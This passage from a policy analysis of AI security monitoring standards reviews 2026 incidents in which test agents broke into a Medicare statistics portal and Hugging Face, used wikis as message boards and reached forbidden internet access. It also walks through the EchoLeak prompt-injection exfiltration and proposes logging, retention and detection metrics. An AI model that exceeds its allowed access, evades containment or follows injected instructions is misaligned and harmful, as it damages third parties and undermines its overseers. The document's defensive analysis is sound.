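Some evidence specific to security also supports scattered knowledge as an explanation. Rao and colleagues class many of the challenges in security monitoring, such as reporting incidents and vulnerabilities, as problems of scattered knowledge. But this explains why the work is difficult better than it explains why standards cover it so briefly. The dates of EN 304 223, a security standard, also show a delay, but it affected design just as much as deployment and monitoring.

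The evidence for the other three explanations is mostly about monitoring in general. Practitioners who complained about differing uses were mainly discussing metrics and performance, and those who complained about baselines, thresholds and ground truth were asking whether a system still works. The cut in the red-teaming provisions suggests that immature methods affect security texts, but it is a single case and concerns testing. Companies plainly have incentives to avoid monitoring, but when DSIT consulted on a security code, the monitoring principle met no more opposition than the other principles.

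DSIT's wish not to be prescriptive may have mattered as much as any of these causes. It affected the whole code but weakened the monitoring provisions more than the rest. The provision on protecting training data from unauthorised access gives developers a fairly clear idea of what to do, but the one on analysing logs leaves operators to decide which logs to analyse, how often and what to look for.

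## What do recent incidents show about missing monitoring?

In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google acknowledged incidents involving their own AI systems. In several of these incidents, agents broke into other organisations' computers during training or testing. The dates help show how much of each delay came from poor monitoring and how much from the way people responded to alerts.

The table also includes an older case where Anthropic caught spies misusing its model. The Medicare dates are in Australian time. A blank cell means the date is unclear.

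| Incident | Start | Developer detects it | Victim told | Public disclosure | Delays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare statistics portal (OpenAI) | 19 June 2026 | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September | From the start: up to 54 days to detection, 83 to notice, 97 to disclosure |
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11 July 2026 | 19 July | 20 July | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI | From the start: 8 days to detection, 9 to notice, 5 and 10 to the two disclosures |
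| Three organisations (Anthropic) | April 2026 (earliest) | | | 30 July | 91 to 120 days from the earliest breach to disclosure |
| Google's case | May 2026 | | | September | 3 to 5 months from start to disclosure |
| Espionage campaign (Anthropic) | | Mid-September 2025 | Over the next ten days | 13 November 2025 | About two months from detection to disclosure |

### The Medicare portal

An OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, while researching spending on medicines. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents tabled in parliament, puts the access in the early hours of 19 June, when it was still 18 June in the US. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. It e-mailed Services Australia, the agency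 that runs the portal, on 10 September, 83 days after the access. (Counting from the US date to the Australian one gives 84.)

OpenAI found the breach in a retrospective review of billions of training and evaluation runs. It started that review after the Hugging Face intrusion in July, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. OpenAI might have had no reason to look if Hugging Face had not noticed its own intruder. Services Australia hadn't noticed anything either. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing in October that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's e-mail.

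Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that the portal had refused the agent's requests before the agent found a way in. Monitoring on either the agent's side or the portal's could have flagged a series of refusals followed by a success. An alert on refusals alone would mostly produce false alarms, because websites routinely refuse automated requests. Services Australia also had logs, which its staff went through after the e-mail arrived to check that the agent had done no more than OpenAI described. Under EN 304 223, an AI system's logs could likewise go unexamined until someone reports an incident, because the standard leaves log analysis optional.

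Slow detection accounts for up to 54 of the 83 days. OpenAI attributed the rest to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Kwon later conceded that it is better to inform victims even with partial information. The company then e-mailed an inbox meant for security tips from the public, where the message went unread for almost 36 hours. Services Australia took the portal offline on the evening of 15 September, more than five days after the e-mail. Better monitoring at OpenAI would not have shortened any of these later delays, which depend on reporting rules and on who reads the reports.

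The Australian government also relied on OpenAI to learn what else had happened. On 24 September, Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said the agents' contacts with three other government websites, including the Victorian health department's, appeared normal and involved only public information. OpenAI later disclosed that agents had retrieved configuration information and survey statistics from a Victorian health reporting system, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government*.

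By October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. It was reviewing around 50 petabytes of data, at a cost of over US$500,000 a day. Few operators have that much data to search, and live monitoring might not have been cheaper. But some attendees at NIST's workshops saw the cost of monitoring as an obstacle, and that cost has to be compared with the cost of searching old records after something goes wrong.

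### Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents broke into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking an internal test of hacking ability and were looking for the answers.

Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to disclose the incident publicly. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an intrusion by an autonomous agent, but the company didn't know which model was behind it. Hugging Face's own monitoring had caught the attack. A language model sorted through security signals, and a combination of those signals revealed the break-in. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.

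On 19 July, OpenAI received the alert that started its own investigation. The next day, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while responding to the attack. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) points out that this exchange is how OpenAI learned it was responsible. According to sources in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, the threat was over by then and the FBI already knew about the attack.

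Hugging Face therefore noticed the attack at least three days before OpenAI did, although its own response may have been slow at first. The attackers spread through its systems over a weekend, and the company has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes on any day. According to Fortune (2026), Hugging Face's forensic report dates the start of the attack to 9 July, which would add two days to each delay in the table.

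The eight days to detection also leave out several earlier signals. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* gives these dates:

- 26 May: around this date, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents, as well as forbidden internet access.
- 27 June: a monitoring tool raised an alert about network scanning. Staff traced it to the hacking test, and the on-call team advised that the test could continue.
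- 5 July: a second alert followed the failure of an internal server. Staff found that agents had taken administrator control of it, took it offline and made repairs.
- 7 July: OpenAI resumed the tests. Agents were back on the internet the next day.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. At least the two alerts are better described as warnings it failed to act on. The first alert came two weeks before the agents compromised Hugging Face, and staff correctly identified its source within the company. Staff had also seen agents using the server to exchange messages, but OpenAI acknowledges that on 5 and 6 July the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about the messages, or didn't know what they meant.

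A standard that only required OpenAI to monitor its test environment and investigate alerts would probably have changed little. The company needed a rule about which findings should stop a test, and a way to report those findings to someone with the authority to stop it. This was harder than it looks in hindsight, because staff who run a hacking test expect to see attacks, and how much the June alert stood out depends on how many harmless ones they received in the same weeks.

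OpenAI argues that the safeguards on its commercial products would have caught the agents. It had switched these safeguards off to measure what the models could do. Afterwards it ran one of the safeguards, a second model that reviews an agent's riskier actions, on records of the incident. It found that this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary. They used runs that the company already knew were bad, so they don't measure how often the reviewer would have raised false alarms in ordinary tests.

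Another of those safeguards, OpenAI's filters for dangerous hacking requests, would have been less useful. The filters would have flagged the agents' answers in the hacking test, including the work the agents were supposed to do, so staff couldn't have used the flags to identify which agent had left the test environment. To do that, staff need to monitor the environment's boundary.

In KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, Kwon says that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests and that an alarm goes off if they use the internet in a way they shouldn't. As a result, he said, OpenAI told the New South Wales government about a later hack within 48 hours. That is much faster than 83 days, but it is one case, described by the company itself, and the agent had still got in.

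Outside accounts support OpenAI's outline of the intrusion itself. The news site breached.company compared four published accounts and found that they agree on the forensic evidence. Three came from OpenAI, Hugging Face and the software supplier JFrog, and the fourth came from METR and Redwood Research, two research organisations that investigated on site without payment.

### Other developers, and a campaign that monitoring caught

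On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, the earliest in April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). In September, Google confirmed a case of its own from May. These dates show how long the public waited to learn of the incidents, but not how long either company took to notice them.

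Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the Australian hearing that the company had also looked for breaches like the Medicare one, reviewing "hundreds of millions of transcripts", and had found none involving Australian government websites. This is reassuring only to the extent that the review could recognise a breach in a transcript, and Orr did not say how well it could.

Outsiders sometimes forced companies to disclose incidents. According to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026), OpenAI admitted in September that its agents had used wiki sites as message boards. Reuters had already reported that a swarm of these agents had taken over a German site.

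The espionage case went better. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Anthropic reported that it had detected suspicious use of Claude Code, its programming agent, in mid-September 2025. It concluded that a Chinese state-sponsored group was using the tool against about 30 organisations. Over the next ten days, Anthropic closed the group's accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

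Anthropic was selling Claude Code as a product and already monitoring customers' accounts for misuse. A customer who directs an agent to attack a company stands out from other customers, whereas an agent that attacks a computer in a hacking test is doing what the testers asked. Anthropic could also stop the campaign by closing accounts, and its staff didn't have to agree on whether to abandon a valuable experiment.

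But the group had succeeded in a small number of intrusions before Anthropic stopped it, so monitoring only limited the damage. The case also shows only that a provider can detect a large campaign. A spy who used the same tool slowly against one organisation, from several accounts, would be harder to notice.

### Testing and internal use

The OpenAI incidents in the table involved systems in testing. The model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, and the Medicare agent was running in an internal evaluation. A monitoring standard that applied only after deployment would not have covered either system.

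EN 304 223 excludes research systems that will not be deployed. This makes sense for a doctoral student who trains a small model on a university computer and deletes it a month later, because she shouldn't have to publish a vulnerability disclosure policy. But the exclusion is based on what the developer plans to do with the system, even though the risk to other people depends on what the system can reach. OpenAI's prototype got into another company's servers even though it was never going to be released to customers.

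The Hugging Face intrusion also shows how awkward the boundary is. The second model was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was selling to customers, though the copies in the test ran without the usual safeguards. OpenAI would have had a good argument that the standard didn't apply to the prototype and a weaker one for GPT-5.6 Sol, even though both took the same test and used the same message board.

The EU's AI Act has a similar exclusion. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before a system goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. A regulator might argue that an agent with access to live government websites is being tested in real-world conditions. A developer could answer that this exception covers trials of a product in its intended use, such as a hospital trying out a diagnostic system on patients, not internal evaluations. Rao and colleagues' definition of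 "post-deployment" is open to the same dispute because it includes partial operation.

One objection to including tests is that developers have to remove safeguards to learn what a model can do. This justifies letting them switch off filters that block the model's actions, but they can still record those actions and watch for traffic leaving the test environment without affecting the result. A more practical objection is that a large developer carries out billions of runs, which is a lot to monitor. A standard could limit the requirement to tests in which an agent can run code or has some path to outside systems. It would have to count indirect paths, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were supposed to have no internet access.

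The October 2026 practices for agents already cover training and evaluation, but they are voluntary and came out after all the incidents in the table.

The victims fall outside AI security standards for a different reason. The Medicare portal was an ageing statistics website, not an AI system, so no AI monitoring provision would have required Services Australia to monitor it. General cyber security standards cover that monitoring. AI standards can put duties on the organisation running an agent, but website owners have to be ready for agents whose developers follow no standard.

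### The study of 480 incident records

The few incidents above come from a handful of companies. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) looked for a broader pattern and reported that continuous monitoring was absent in 90.6% of incidents.

One study began with 1,365 records in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI. It kept incidents from 2020 to 2026 that were relevant to governance after deployment and excluded malicious misuse, misinformation, scams, impersonation and copyright disputes, which left 480. A program then searched the reports for words suggesting that an organisation had monitored its system, informed the authorities or taken other steps that the EU's AI Act, the EU's data protection law or NIST's risk management framework calls for.

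An incident report that doesn't mention monitoring is weak evidence that there was none. A journalist who writes about a wrongful arrest after a faulty face match will describe the arrest and the match, but may never ask whether the police force checked the software's error rate. The AI Incident Database's page *Services Australia* summarizes the Medicare case in a short paragraph about what the agent reached and whom OpenAI told. The Hugging Face intrusion is an even clearer example. Press reports from July contained little sign of monitoring at OpenAI before the attack, but the company's August report revealed two alerts.

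Mumtaz and colleagues recognise this problem and have a separate category for insufficient evidence, but the 90.6% figure does not seem to reflect it. They classified 77.1% of the incidents, or about 370, as failing to comply with the AI Act's rule on monitoring by providers. Their percentages imply that about 45 incidents complied at least partly, which leaves about 65 in neither group. Those 65 must count as "absent" to reach 90.6%. Even the 77.1% figure does not measure lawbreaking, because the rule covers only high-risk systems and does not apply yet.

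Organisations detected only 24 of the study's 480 incidents themselves, and outsiders found the rest. In 87.5% of those 24 incidents, the organisation complied at least partly with the monitoring rule, compared with 5.3% of the others. Mumtaz and colleagues suggest that internal monitoring may lead to better compliance, but warn that the group is small and that organisations which monitor may be better run in general. The comparison is also circular, because their test for compliance included how the incident came to light, so an organisation that found its own problem was likely to pass.

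The sample is further limited as evidence about security because it leaves out malicious misuse, which security monitoring is largely meant to find. It also contains few problems that organisations caught early, since a bank that blocks a poisoned update before any customer notices has little reason to tell a journalist. Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge that this bias may inflate the share of incidents found by outsiders.

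The same bias affects the cases in the table, so none of this evidence can show how often monitoring prevents harm. To estimate that, researchers would need to know how many attacks or unauthorised actions took place, how many the monitors caught, and how many of those would have done damage if nobody had stepped in. Companies would have to publish their near misses as well as their failures. Until they do, the companies that search their records most thoroughly and report what they find will tend to appear worse than companies that don't search at all.

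## What would a monitoring standard have to require operators to record?

OpenAI found the Medicare breach by searching records it had kept of its agents' past runs. EN 304 223 requires operators to log the actions of a system and its users, but an operator could comply with a log that lacks the detail needed for such a search.

The logging guidance in general IT security standards is strongest on how to protect logs and how long to keep them. But the logs those standards describe leave out the text that a model reads and writes, which would contain much of the evidence of an attack on the model.

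### What general IT standards require

ISO/IEC 27001 sets requirements for managing information security, and ISO/IEC 27002 gives guidance on individual controls, including control 8.15 on logging. According to The Art of Service's *ISO 27002:2022 8.15*, a commercial summary, organisations should generate, keep, protect and analyse logs of activity, faults and other relevant events. Each entry should contain details such as the user's ID, the time, the device and the network address. High Table's *ISO 27001:2022 Annex A 8.15 Logging* lists events to consider logging, including successful and rejected access attempts, configuration changes, use of special privileges and file access. According to ISMS.online, the control combines three older ones and adds advice on analysing logs and managing those from cloud services. It does not set a retention period or a deadline for reading the logs.

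*Information Security Continuous Monitoring (ISCM) for Federal Information Systems and Organizations* (Dempsey, Chawla and colleagues, 2011), also known as SP 800-137, is NIST's guidance for US agencies. It covers a broad program in which an agency tracks its equipment, its vulnerabilities, the threats it faces and whether its security controls still work. NIST's glossary entry *information security continuous monitoring (ISCM)* defines "continuous" as often enough to support decisions about risk, so an agency could check one control every hour and another every year.

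The payment card industry is much more specific. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), or PCI DSS, requires organisations to log seven kinds of event, such as each person's access to card data, everything an administrator does, and any pause in the logging itself. Each entry must contain six details:

- the user
- the type of event
- the date and time
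- whether the action succeeded
- where it originated
- which data, component or service it affected

Automated tools must review the most important logs at least once a day. Organisations must keep logs for at least 12 months, with the latest three months immediately available. The standard also explains how an assessor should check each requirement, for example by examining the log settings and a sample of the data.

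For less critical systems, PCI DSS lets the organisation choose how often to review the logs but requires it to justify the choice in a risk analysis. The PCI Security Standards Council's *To which devices does PCI DSS Requirement 10.4.2 apply?* gives print servers and stock-control systems as examples. PCI DSS is a precedent for a standard that fixes some numbers and makes organisations set and justify the others.

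### What ordinary logs catch and miss

Ordinary logs help detect a thief using a stolen password. If someone logs in to a bank employee's account at 3 a.m. from a country where the bank has no staff, then downloads 4,000 files, the log records the time, the network address and the files, and software can compare them with the employee's normal habits. The same logs can also help reveal a new administrator account that nobody approved or an unusual amount of traffic leaving a server.

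Now suppose a stranger e-mails the employee a message with hidden instructions for the bank's AI assistant. The employee logs in as usual and asks for a summary of the day's mail. The assistant reads the message, follows the instructions and opens a confidential file, which the employee is allowed to see. PCI DSS's six details would all look normal, because they would show an authorised user successfully opening a permitted file from the usual computer. They don't include the text of the e-mail, which contains the instructions.

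Another gap affects chatbots that serve the public. PCI DSS's logging requirements do not apply to consumers' activity, so they wouldn't cover what a cardholder types to a bank's chatbot.

PCI DSS doesn't mention AI by name, as jcmunera points out in *AI in Payment Environments*. The PCI Security Standards Council covered AI in separate guidance, which My Payment Savvy's *Payment Data and AI Tools* dates to September 2025. The council's *AI Principles* confirms that AI systems must meet the existing requirements wherever those apply. It also recommends that, where possible, logs be good enough to audit the prompts and the reasoning that led to an output. This addition suggests that the council's six details are not enough for AI.

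### The record, layer by layer

A standard for AI systems could leave the general duties to these documents and specify what to add for each request. A request here means one question or task, together with everything the system does in response. The record would need seven layers:

- **Identity:** the user, account and session, and for an agent, the person or program that gave it the task.
- **Inputs:** the user's message and everything else the model read, such as e-mails, web pages, retrieved documents and stored memories.
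- **Versions:** the model, the system prompt and the main settings in force at the time.
- **Outputs:** the model's complete answer, before other software filtered or formatted it.
- **Tool calls:** the tool, the exact instruction sent to it, the permission used and the result, including any refusal.
- **Safeguard decisions:** which filters checked the request, their versions and what they decided.
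- **Configuration changes:** who changed a permission, filter or data source, and when.

The first and last layers overlap with ordinary IT logs. The five in between are mostly specific to AI.

When an AI system retrieves text from outside the organization, the operator needs to keep a copy of it. If the log contains only a web page's address, an attacker can change the page before anyone investigates. A hash, a short code calculated from the text, would show that the page had changed but not what it used to contain. For an internal document, a reference and a hash may be enough if the document store keeps old versions.

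Version numbers help an investigator explain why an instruction had no effect one day but worked the next. Operators would still need to log the output, because a model can answer the same input differently each time. If an investigator replays an attack and gets a harmless answer, that does not show that the original answer was harmless.

Operators would have to record the raw text of the output because some of it may be invisible on the user's screen. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a flaw that could cause Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office software, to put data from a user's inbox into a link as invisible characters. A screenshot of the answer would not have shown that data.

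The entry for a tool call should come from the software that carries out the call, not from the agent's description of what it did. The agent's written reasoning is still worth keeping, since a mismatch between it and the entry is suspicious.

Operators should also log the cases where a safeguard found nothing wrong. If a harmful message gets through, an investigator needs to know whether the filter checked the message and allowed it or never ran, because the two failures need different fixes.

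### Matching attacks to fields

The table shows which fields would help reveal each kind of attack on an AI system, and what an operator could miss even after logging all seven layers.

| Attack | Fields that help reveal it | What may stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Outside text that the model read, followed by an output or tool call the user didn't ask for | Instructions worded like ordinary business mail |
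| Data poisoning after release | User feedback and new training examples, who supplied them, and the model version before and after | Poison in a model that another company trained |
| Model extraction | Number and content of queries, compared across accounts; network addresses | Slow copying through accounts with no visible connection |
| Misuse by a legitimate user | Full prompts and outputs over a whole session or several sessions | The user's purpose |
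| Unauthorised action by an agent | The assigned task, permissions, tool calls, refusals and results | Actions by a route that the tool software doesn't control |

Operators have to compare accounts to detect attacks such as model extraction. A competitor can stay within the limit on each account by spreading its queries across many accounts, and only an operator who compares the content or origin of the queries would connect them.

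Logs help least when a model was poisoned before the operator received it. They can show when odd behaviour began and which version produced it, but not the cause.

### A worked example: EchoLeak

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an outsider steal data by sending one e-mail. Researchers at Aim Security found it in January 2025 and told Microsoft, which fixed it in May. The researchers published it on 11 June. Microsoft rated its severity at 9.3 out of 10, and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it at 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft knew of no customer who had been attacked through the flaw.

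*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how the attack worked. The attacker's e-mail contained instructions that read like a normal business request, so Microsoft's filter for injected prompts let it through. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot retrieved the e-mail along with internal material, followed the instructions, and put confidential data into the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's software automatically tried to load the image, which sent the data out through a Microsoft Teams service on the list of approved sites. The employee didn't have to click anything and might have noticed only a broken image.

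Reddy and Gujral worked from public information and did not reproduce the attack. The table below illustrates what a full log could contain and is not taken from Microsoft's records.

| Logged event | Main fields | What an investigator loses without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The mail system receives the message | Message ID, sender, recipients, time | Where the attack came from and who else received it |
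| 2. The employee asks Copilot a question | User, session, text of the question | Evidence that the employee didn't ask for data to leave |
| 3. Copilot retrieves the e-mail and internal files | Message ID, file names, text retrieved | The connection between the e-mail and the leak |
| 4. The injection filter checks the e-mail | Filter version, decision | Whether the filter failed or never ran |
| 5. The model writes its answer | Model and system prompt versions, raw output | Which data the model put into the address |
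| 6. The link filter checks the answer | Filter version, links found, decision | Which defence to repair |
| 7. The image request leaves through Teams | Full address, destination, time | Evidence that the data actually left |

An investigator could start with the suspicious address in event 7 and find the same address in the raw output of event 5. That output would have a request ID, which the system assigned when the employee asked the question and attached to every later step. Searching for that ID would return events 2 to 6. Event 3 would contain the e-mail's message ID, which leads back to event 1 and to any colleagues who received the same message.

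Failing to record the retrieval layer would be the most damaging gap. The attacker told Copilot not to mention the e-mail, so neither the question nor the visible answer would point to it. Without a record of event 3, an investigator would see an employee ask an ordinary question and the assistant leak a secret for no apparent reason. The investigator might blame the model, or even the employee, and leave the attacker's message in other people's inboxes.

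The minimal chatbot log that Sotiropoulos suggests would contain only part of event 2. Adding the full text of every question would help the operator little, because the employee's question was innocent.

Reddy and Gujral recommend logging prompts, sources and outgoing traffic, which together cover the most important events in the table. They also rate several defences against each step of the attack, and judge that monitoring outgoing traffic for personal data and web addresses would not have stopped the leak. This rating is an informed guess, because they ran no experiments. It also concerns prevention, and a company can still use a record of outgoing traffic to find out the next day what it lost.

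The customer may be unable to collect event 7. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes ShadowLeak, a similar flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research tool. The tool sent the stolen data from the provider's servers, so the request could be missing from both the user's browser history and the employer's monitoring of its computers. For services like this, a complete record depends on the provider sharing its logs.

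### Common formats and agent identifiers

The seven events in the EchoLeak table would come from at least three programs: the mail system, the assistant and the software that displays the answer. Rao and colleagues list logging across distributed infrastructure as one of the challenges of monitoring. If one program labels the user "account" and another uses "principal", someone has to match the names before the investigation can begin.

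OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, provides a widely used format for following a request through several programs. It gives each request a trace ID, which serves the same purpose as the request ID in the example. Its conventions for generative AI add standard names for details such as the model, the number of tokens, the conversation and the tool called. Recording the text of messages is optional, partly because it may be sensitive, so an operator who keeps the default settings could be unable to reconstruct EchoLeak.

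In 2025 the project still labelled these conventions as in development, so the names could change. A standard written now would do better to specify the information a log must contain and let operators use any format that can carry it. This would also fit the ISO/IEC preference for specifying how something must perform rather than how it is built. The international logging standard, ISO/IEC 24970, could help settle the common terms.

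Agents make it harder to record who took an action. If a bank runs 40 copies of an agent under one employee's account, a log that names only the employee can't show which copy deleted a file. The PCI Security Standards Council recommends giving AI systems their own credentials, which staff can track and revoke. The log also needs an ID for each copy and each task, and when one agent passes work to another, it needs to show which agent started which. The bank could then stop one faulty copy and leave the other 39 running.

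No format for these identifiers has become universal, and an agent that visits another company's website usually has no agreed way to identify its operator. The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked a framework for granting and auditing agents' permissions in outside systems third in importance among AI security priorities, which gives some indication of how much this problem matters to people in the field.

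### Protecting the logs

An intruder who can edit the logs can remove the evidence. The PCI Security Standards Council requires organisations to limit who can read logs, prevent people from changing them and promptly copy them to a central server or another medium that is hard to alter. Software must raise an alert if anyone modifies existing entries. Organisations must also detect and deal with failures of the logging system, since an attacker may switch it off. An AI standard could adopt all these requirements unchanged.

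An operator can also include in each entry a hash of the entry before it. If someone deletes or rewrites an entry, the later hashes no longer match. An administrator could still recalculate all the hashes, so the operator should regularly deposit the latest one with somebody outside the administrator's control.

PCI DSS requires organisations to synchronise their clocks. In the EchoLeak example, the mail system and the assistant record events separately, so if one clock were ten minutes fast, the leak could appear to have happened before the employee asked the question.

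AI systems add two complications. First, an agent with administrator access could tamper with its own record, so the October 2026 practices advise operators to keep logs out of an agent's reach. Second, logs of prompts contain the attacker's instructions word for word, and those instructions could also influence a language model that reviews the logs. The PCI council accepts AI for reviewing logs but warns that, in the worst case, the system could keep reporting that all is well when it isn't. An operator can reduce this risk by also using simple software to run fixed checks, such as whether data went to an unknown address.

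### How long to keep them

A short retention period protects privacy, but investigators often learn of an attack late. OpenAI took up to 54 days to detect the Medicare breach, so with a 30-day limit it might have deleted the record of that run. Services Australia learned of it on day 83, and if it had kept its own logs for only 30 days, it couldn't have checked what the agent had done. PCI DSS requires three months of logs to be immediately available, so under that rule the relevant entries would still have been there.

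Flaws like EchoLeak create a similar need even when nobody has reported an attack. Microsoft's customers learned of EchoLeak on 11 June 2025. A cautious customer would then have wanted to search its logs for signs that someone had exploited the flaw before the fix in May. The customer could search only as far back as its log retention period allowed.

| Retention period | Earliest entry available on 11 June 2025 | Coverage of the period before the fix |
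|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 12 May 2025 | Less than three weeks, possibly none |
| 3 months | 11 March 2025 | About the last two months |
| 6 months | 11 December 2024 | Everything since the researchers found the flaw |
| 12 months | 11 June 2024 | Also several months before they found it |

The response to EchoLeak was not unusually slow. *Trust No AI* reports that researchers discovered the earlier Copilot flaw in February 2024 and Microsoft fixed it that July. ShadowLeak's discoverers reported it in June 2025, and OpenAI acknowledged in September that it had been resolved. In all three cases, more than six weeks passed between the first report and the final step. Researchers found these flaws, but an actual attack could stay hidden for longer because the attacker has no reason to report it.

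The EU AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs would just about have been enough for EchoLeak. Twelve months, the minimum under PCI DSS and ETSI's suggestion for a chatbot, would leave more margin.

Storage is rarely the main obstacle to logging text. A bank's chatbot that had 100,000 conversations a day, at 12 kilobytes each, would produce about 440 gigabytes of logs a year. Even if retrieved documents made the logs ten times larger, they would fit on one large disk. Agents that work for hours and read thousands of files produce far more, as OpenAI's 50 petabytes show, and their operators may have to be more selective about what they record.

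### Privacy

The larger problem with keeping full text is that it often contains sensitive information. Customers tell a bank's chatbot about their debts and divorces, and employees paste unreleased accounts into an office assistant. The PCI Security Standards Council advises organisations to store only essential information in logs. If customers type card numbers into a chatbot, the log will also contain card data, which the bank has to protect under the rest of PCI DSS.

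Operators can reduce the risk in several ways, but each makes an investigator's work harder in a different way. One is redaction, in which software removes names, account numbers and passwords before storing the text. In the EchoLeak example, the software might remove the stolen data from the image's address, and the investigator would know that something had leaked but not what. Replacing each value with a consistent code preserves some of this information. If account 4471 becomes "customer A" everywhere in the log, the investigator can still see that a detail from customer A's file appeared in the outgoing address. Redaction also misses some sensitive data. If an attacker scrambles the data before sending it, the software may not catch it, and the log will still contain the secret.

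Aggregated analysis intrudes less on individuals' privacy because software sorts conversations into groups and staff see only a description of each group, as with Anthropic's tool Clio. This could reveal a sudden rise in requests for malicious code or 200 accounts asking suspiciously similar questions. It would probably miss a single poisoned e-mail to one employee, because that conversation would be included in a group such as "summarising mail". If the operator then deletes the original conversations, nobody can search them for the e-mail.

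With tiered access, the operator keeps the full text but lets most staff see only times, identifiers and safeguard decisions. To open a conversation, staff must give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the system logs each access. This delays investigators, which could matter if an attack begins when the approver is unavailable. The operator can allow emergency access and review its use afterwards. But the operator still stores all the private text, so a thief who gets past the controls can steal it.

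Short retention protects people best because nobody can steal or misuse a deleted conversation. It also hinders an investigator most when they learn of an attack after the deletion date, because no approval procedure can recover the text.

For most operators, tiered access would preserve the most evidence for a given amount of exposure, especially if they replaced passwords, card numbers and similar details with consistent codes. A standard could require operators to keep identifiers, versions, safeguard decisions, tool calls and the destinations of outgoing data for twelve months. It could set a shorter period for full text, such as six months. It could also require operators to suspend deletion of related entries as soon as an alert or report arrives. Tool calls and web addresses can contain private text, so operators would have to redact that text when the shorter period ends.

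Operators could also keep some kinds of text longer than others. In an attack like EchoLeak, the best evidence is the outsider's e-mail and the model's answer, so the operator of an office assistant could delete employees' questions sooner. A public chatbot's users may themselves be the attackers, so its operator would keep their messages longer as evidence.

Six months may still be too long for some systems. A charity that runs a chatbot for victims of domestic violence could reasonably decide that a leaked conversation would do more harm than an unsolved attack. The standard could let such operators choose a shorter period if they explain in writing which attacks they could no longer investigate.

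## How well would monitoring have to detect attacks, and how could that be checked?

An operator with complete logs still has to find the attacks in them. Principle 12 of EN 304 223 sets no level of performance for detecting attacks. Gekker and colleagues propose that monitoring standards specify detection latencies, false positive rates and coverage in objectively verifiable terms.

To set their agenda, the team interviewed senior people in AI and security, then held a workshop where 14 participants from industry, government and civil society refined and scored a list of priorities. Seven more experts judged how hard each priority would be to carry out. AI security standards came seventh for cost-effectiveness and missed the top ten for importance. The experts chose and ranked the topics, but individual authors wrote the detailed sections, so the monitoring proposal is specialist opinion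 that the workshop did not vote on. The proposal contains no figures. RAND had independent reviewers check the paper because some of its authors work for companies that could profit from its advice.

### What to measure

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Detection rate | Attacks flagged ÷ all attacks |
| False positive rate | Harmless events flagged ÷ all harmless events |
| Detection latency | Time of the alert − time the attack began |
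| Coverage of activity | Events the monitor checks ÷ all events |
| Coverage of attack types | Listed types the monitor can detect ÷ all types on the list |

The proposal omits the detection rate, which a standard would need. A monitor that read every message but never raised an alarm would have full coverage of activity, a false positive rate of zero, and no detections from which to calculate latency.

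Monitoring can only catch attacks in the conversations it covers. If a bank monitors 80% of its chatbot's conversations and catches 95% of the attacks in them, it catches 76% of all attacks, provided that attacks are equally common in monitored and unmonitored conversations. But attackers may favor the unmonitored ones. If the bank monitors the chatbot on its website but not in its phone app, attackers who discover this will use the app.

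Latency is hard to define because an average detection time leaves out attacks that nobody detects. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) recommends that organisations set targets for mean time to detection, in proportion to the risk, and decide in advance what happens when they miss a target, such as an outside audit. But this mean can rise when a monitor improves. Suppose a monitor flags six attacks out of ten after one minute each and misses the other four. Its mean time to detection is one minute. If the operator improves the monitor so that it also catches the other four, after ten hours each, the mean rises to about four hours.

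A standard could avoid this by combining the two measures, for example by requiring a monitor to flag at least 90% of a given type of attack within five minutes, so that a missed attack counts as a failure. The standard would also have to define when each type of attack begins. It could count data poisoning from when the first bad example arrives or from when the operator retrains the model on it, perhaps months later. Sidhu and colleagues accept that some harms have no clear starting point and will take longer to detect.

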